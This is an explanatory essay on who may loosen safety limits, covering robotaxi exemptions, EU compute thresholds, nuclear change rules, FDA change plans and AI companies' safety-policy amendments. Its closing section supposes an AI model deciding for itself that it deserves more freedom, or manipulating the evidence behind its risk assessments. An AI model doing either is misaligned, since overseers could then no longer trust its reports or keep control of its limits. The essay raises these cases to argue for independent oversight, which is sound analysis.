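Several US safety standards are written for cars with human drivers. A robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals cannot meet them, so its maker needs a temporary exemption from the Secretary of Transportation. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* limits most exemptions to 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12-month period, for up to two years at a time. The Secretary must invite public comment on the application, find that the exemption is in the public interest and publish the reasons for granting it. A maker can qualify by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet every standard, though there are other grounds for approval.

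The Secretary can attach conditions or exempt fewer vehicles, but only Congress can raise the cap. The cap has not changed since at least 1994, long before driverless taxis were available.

Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Gioino reports that the exemption lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles. Zoox had about 50 cars in Las Vegas that August, so it was far from needing a higher cap there.

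Congress has considered raising the cap. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that a draft by Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise it to 90,000 vehicles a year and let exemptions last five years. The committee passed Guthrie's vehicle safety bill in May, but lawyers at Holland & Knight noted in June that the bill contained no major provisions on automated vehicles (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The Senate was still drafting its own bill.

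The Department of Transportation could make the statutory cap of 2,500 irrelevant for some cars without changing it. In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only to drive themselves (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The head of the federal vehicle safety regulator said the agency would "absolutely" consider dropping the steering-wheel requirement too (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026). A car that meets the revised standards needs no exemption, so its maker could sell any number. The change would be lawful and open to public scrutiny, because the department would first have to go through a public rulemaking, but it would not need a vote in Congress.

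Congress can also move authority from one body to another. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee advanced in February, would override state laws on automated vehicles (Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026)). By mid-June the full committee had not agreed on it. Another House committee voted 62 to 2 in May for a five-year transportation funding bill that includes rules for automated trucks. Peters and colleagues write that the rules would require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The rules would also confirm that existing federal power to override state truck safety laws extends to automated trucks. California's new truck permits could then lose some of their force without a vote in California.

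### What regulators may change

The Nevada Transportation Authority must approve changes to a robotaxi company's operating conditions in advance. Whether a change needs approval depends on its subject, not its size. A company needs approval to add one street to its map, but it can add a thousand cars without approval if its fleet stays below its cap. California's rule on top speeds does depend on size, and a company may raise its top speed by up to 15 miles per hour without asking. A rule based on subject is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate a risk, but it makes the regulator review trivial changes and can leave large ones unreviewed.

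The European Commission has authority over individual companies and can also change a legal threshold. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The legislature set that figure in 2024 but told the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

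A fixed computing threshold becomes looser as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then two years after a model was trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with about a ninth of the computing power, and the new model would fall below the threshold. As developers use more computing power, more models also rise above the threshold, including some that are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can lower the threshold to correct the first problem or raise it to correct the second.

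The European Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection from either blocks the change. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

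California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. This keeps the choice with elected lawmakers, though it is slower than the European procedure.

### What local governments control

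Local governments often have to deal with deployments they had no power to approve. A Clark County spokesperson told Gioino that the county does not authorize robotaxis but that "we are directly impacted by the operations", and named its fire department, business licensing office and airport among those affected. The county does have authority at the airport, where its aviation department must approve any service. San Francisco took similar concerns to the federal government after traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

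London has somewhat more power. Under Great Britain's pilot scheme, a national agency issues permits for driverless passenger services, but the local licensing authority must first consent to any service that resembles a taxi or private-hire car. In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL). TfL can therefore keep such a service out of London, but it has no express power to set the size of the company's fleet.

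In October 2026 the London Assembly's transport committee asked the government to let TfL issue and withdraw the permits and set fleet limits when the full regulations take effect, which the government plans for 2027. The committee regarded the current permits as an interim arrangement for small trials, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). Sadiq Khan, the mayor, was also lobbying for more powers.

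Khan's reasons for a possible cap were congestion, air quality and the livelihoods of taxi and private-hire drivers. A good safety record would address none of these concerns. If TfL gets the power to set a fleet limit, it should state the limit's purpose. Otherwise, a company could spend a year collecting crash data that won't help if the decision depends on traffic.

Local authority makes it harder to approve services that cross city boundaries. If ten neighboring cities each had a veto, and each had an independent 90% chance of consenting, a service across all ten would have only about a 35% chance of approval. National approval avoids this, but the national agency doesn't have to handle local problems such as routing a fire engine around a stalled car. As a compromise, the national regulator could judge the driving system, and each city could limit the number of vehicles, their hours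 or their streets for local reasons.

### Changes a nuclear plant may make without approval

US nuclear plants have the most detailed of these tests. Operators change equipment and procedures too often for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to review every change. Under 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may make a change without NRC approval if it does not alter the technical specifications in the plant's license and passes eight tests. These tests compare the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand.

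The table combines the eight tests into five rows. The last column illustrates how a city might apply the same idea to robotaxis.

| The operator needs approval if the change would | A robotaxi equivalent |
|---|---|
| Cause more than a minimal increase in how often an analyzed accident happens, or in how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction | Starting to brake later for pedestrians |
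| Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction | Raising the top speed |
| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | Driving on freeways for the first time |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material | Changing the minimum braking performance on which the safety case relies |
| Depart from the approved method of analysis | No longer counting late takeovers as failures |

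The third row covers changes that look harmless in the average figures. Freeway driving, for example, might lower a fleet's crash rate per mile but would still need approval because it introduces high-speed crashes. The fifth row stops an operator from passing the other tests by changing how it does the calculation.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed defines "minimal" numerically. If engineers have calculated how often an accident happens, an increase of up to 10% in that frequency normally counts as minimal. For consequences, a single change may raise the calculated radiation dose by up to 10% of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 units and the current dose is 5, the change may raise the dose by 2 units, to 7.

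These small steps can still add up, because the operator updates the safety report as the plant changes. Ten changes that each used a tenth of the remaining gap would raise the dose from 5 to about 18. Eight increases of 10% would more than double the frequency of an accident. The operator must keep a written evaluation of each change and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, so inspectors have a chance to notice the trend. A running total measured from the last approved design, as Denney and Pai recommend for aircraft, would make the trend easier to see.

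The rule also depends on the operator's analysis being right. Around 2010, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant and used 50.59 for much of the redesign. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of others. The plant never restarted. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had missed an opportunity to question the company's evaluation during a 2009 inspection. A full review might also have missed the fault, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam around the tubes.

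These tests date from 1999. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole and issue the final rules by November 2026.

### Change plans for AI medical devices

In December 2022 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device itself. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without another submission. Normally the maker of a typical moderate-risk device must file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves with retraining.

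The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three things:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol that sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, with the results that the update must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let the company retrain the software on images from new scanners, but release an update only if it still detects at least 92% of strokes in a test set. The plan would not let the company extend the software to detecting tumors, and changing the plan itself would generally require the FDA's approval.

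The number of test cases matters as much as the 92% pass mark. If retraining had reduced the true detection rate to 90%, the software would still have about a 32% chance of passing a test with 100 stroke cases, but only about a 2% chance with 1,000. If a plan fixed the pass mark but let the company choose the number of cases, the company would still control much of the decision.

The nuclear rule can cover a change that nobody foresaw, because the operator judges its effects when it comes up. An FDA plan covers only changes that someone could describe in advance, so it suits an update to a stroke detector better than the replacement of a general AI model with a much more capable one, whose new abilities the developer may discover only after training.

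### How AI companies amend their own policies

Each AI developer decides how to amend its own frontier safety framework.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes or reviews a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it | An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation | No named body |
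| Who approves it | The board | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | No named body |
| Who else has a role | The company consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies oversee safety decisions |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the clearest procedure. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and log the changes.

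The trust has less power over the policy than over some decisions that Anthropic makes under it. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its rivals' models already create similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. But the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so in principle it could remove the trust's veto even if the trust objected. The trust's influence over who sits on the board makes this less likely. Requiring the trust's approval for any amendment that reduces the trust's powers would prevent it.

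For ordinary risk reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and then inform the board and the trust. GovAI suggested that Anthropic require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, and argued that this would have little downside.

At OpenAI, an advisory group can recommend against a change, but the chief executive can overrule the group, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. The board's power is useful only if directors learn about the decision in time and understand it well enough to object.

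Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) states that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is good enough.

### What the law requires when a policy changes

Three sets of rules now deal with changes to these frameworks.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
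|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| Who must follow it | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Companies that sign it |
| Routine review | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt the framework |
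| After a change | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | Record what changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days |
| Does an authority approve the change first? | No | No | No |

SB 53 also requires a company to comply with its published framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives a voluntary promise legal force while it remains in the framework. But a company can usually weaken or withdraw the promise by publishing a new version and a justification, provided that the framework still covers the topics the law lists.

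The 30 days start when the rule changes, so a company could release a model under a looser rule and explain the new rule four weeks later. The European code sets a shorter deadline but requires less public disclosure. The full text goes to the AI Office, and the company may publish only a summary.

GovAI notes that Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Anthropic says it will use separate documents where the law differs from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, Anthropic could weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy without having to justify the change to the state, though the policy itself would still require a change log.

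Congress could also override both state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A company might then have to justify its changes only if the federal law required it to.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

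The person who wants to expand a deployment usually has the best information and the strongest reason to read it favorably. A separate approver can catch mistakes and wishful thinking. Before the *Challenger* launch, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, could both impose a launch constraint and waive it, so he didn't have to persuade anyone outside the project.

Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound proposals and 30% of unsound ones. If three such reviewers judge independently and must all approve a proposal, they will approve 2.7% of the unsound proposals and reject 27% of the sound ones. If all three rely on a report that the proposer wrote, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding reviewers will help much less.

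Formal separation between the proposer and the approver can also be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's chief executive proposes changes to the policy and sits on the board that approves them. The company could ask him to abstain from those votes. It could also give the board a budget to commission its own analysis, so that it relies less on his account.

### Letting many people tighten and few people loosen

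California's DMV can restrict a robotaxi company immediately, but the company needs the DMV's approval each time before any car operates under looser limits. Any company can copy this arrangement internally by letting any of several safety officers pause an expansion but only the board resume it. Anthropic's policy allows the company to be more cautious than the rules require, so it could pause the release of new models in November without amending the policy (Eadicicco).

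Giving more people the power to pause leads to more mistaken pauses. If five officers each have a 5% chance a year of stopping a safe expansion, the company has a 23% chance a year of at least one unnecessary stop. It can limit the damage by requiring a quick review. California does this for emergency restrictions by requiring the department to hold a hearing within 21 days of a company's request.

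If the reviewers miss their deadline, the pause should stay in place and the board should have to explain the delay. If the pause ended automatically, a busy board could loosen a limit by doing nothing, as with the cap that doubles every quarter unless someone objects.

Someone also has to decide which changes count as loosening. Anthropic's revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons was looser for some models and stricter for others. A sensible default is to treat a mixed change as a loosening and use the slower procedure.

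### Notice, published reasons and outside review

Anthropic may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object. In 2025, it narrowed its rule on insider theft eight days before the rule first applied to a model, and described the change on its policy page as a "minor revision" (Anthropic). If 30 days' notice had been required, critics could have asked why the company was narrowing the rule just before having to meet it. Under such a requirement, the company could still tighten a rule immediately, and could loosen one in an emergency if it explained why it could not wait.

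When a company publishes its reasons for a change, outsiders can check whether the same argument would also justify the next one. They also need the exact text, because the company decides which changes to highlight in a summary. Anthropic publishes redlines, which mark the differences between versions. The February version of its policy required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each risk report, while the July version requires only that the company ask for comprehensive internal feedback. But the July version requires the trust's approval of outside reviewers, where the February version required only consultation.

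Those outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, and they may publish any concern, apart from confidential information. They have no veto, and Anthropic does not have to wait for their comments before it acts. Anthropic says it is working toward finishing the outside review before the board and the trust conduct theirs (Anthropic).

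Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and to protect staff who report violations of the policy. Employees see more than any outsider and can notice when the published version leaves something out. But they depend on the company for their salaries and may own its shares, so they cannot replace independent reviewers. GovAI warned that without broader outside review, Anthropic will in effect be judging its own work.

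### Slowness, capture and lack of expertise

Each of these checks takes time. The Commission's computing threshold could take six months to change even after the Commission has chosen a new number. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks that AI models can handle would about triple in that time. Delay does more harm when the old limit is too loose than when it is strict, because the danger continues until the limit changes. This is a reason to let a regulator tighten a threshold temporarily while the full procedure runs.

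Moving authority from the operator to a regulator also creates a risk of capture, in which the regulator comes to serve an industry's interests. Nevada gave each robotaxi company the fleet size it requested, but that alone does not prove capture, since state law left the regulator little room to refuse. Capture can also keep a limit too low, because existing taxi companies gain from a small robotaxi fleet even if the robotaxis are safer than their own drivers. Publishing the calculation behind a limit makes either kind of influence easier to detect.

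A regulator that lacks expertise can become dependent on the companies it supervises. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers do some certification work for it, partly because it does not have enough specialists. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. According to a 2019 investigation by *The Seattle Times*, Boeing's safety analysis gave 0.6 degrees as the most the software could move the tail at a time. Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees during flight tests, but the analysis still contained the old figure. The software could also move the tail repeatedly after a false sensor reading.

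Two crashes killed 346 people. In 2020 a House committee concluded that delegating work to Boeing employees had created conflicts of interest. Under a test like the nuclear rule's, a fourfold increase in an automated system's power would have been very hard to classify as minimal. But the test would have worked only if someone with the authority to stop the change had known about it.

The shortage of expertise may be worse for advanced AI, because much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies that develop it. Anthropic says there are no well-established organizations or procedures for the kind of review it wants. Evaluators who work inside a company can learn more than those who see only its reports, but if they stay for years they may start to share its assumptions. Rotating them would help, but their replacements would need training.

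### Why a system should not widen its own limits

Suppose the delivery robots in the earlier example could raise their own top speed whenever they recorded few near misses. A robot that was bad at detecting pedestrians would be dangerous, but it would record hardly any near misses because it would not detect the people it nearly hit. It would then raise its top speed.

An AI model that judged its own readiness would have the same problem. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, asks them to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. The same errors that make a limit necessary could also make the model wrongly certain that it deserves more freedom.

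A model might also influence its limits indirectly. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate much of the company's research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and could be capable of manipulating the evidence. If a model writes the tests, runs them and summarizes the results, the person who signs the final approval may add little. That person needs some evidence produced independently of the model, such as tests that people designed or raw records that the model could not edit.

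A system may still narrow its own limits in many cases. For example, a robotaxi can pull over in thick fog, and an agent can ask for approval before it deletes a file. These restrictions also need some planning, as Baidu's stalled cars in Wuhan showed.
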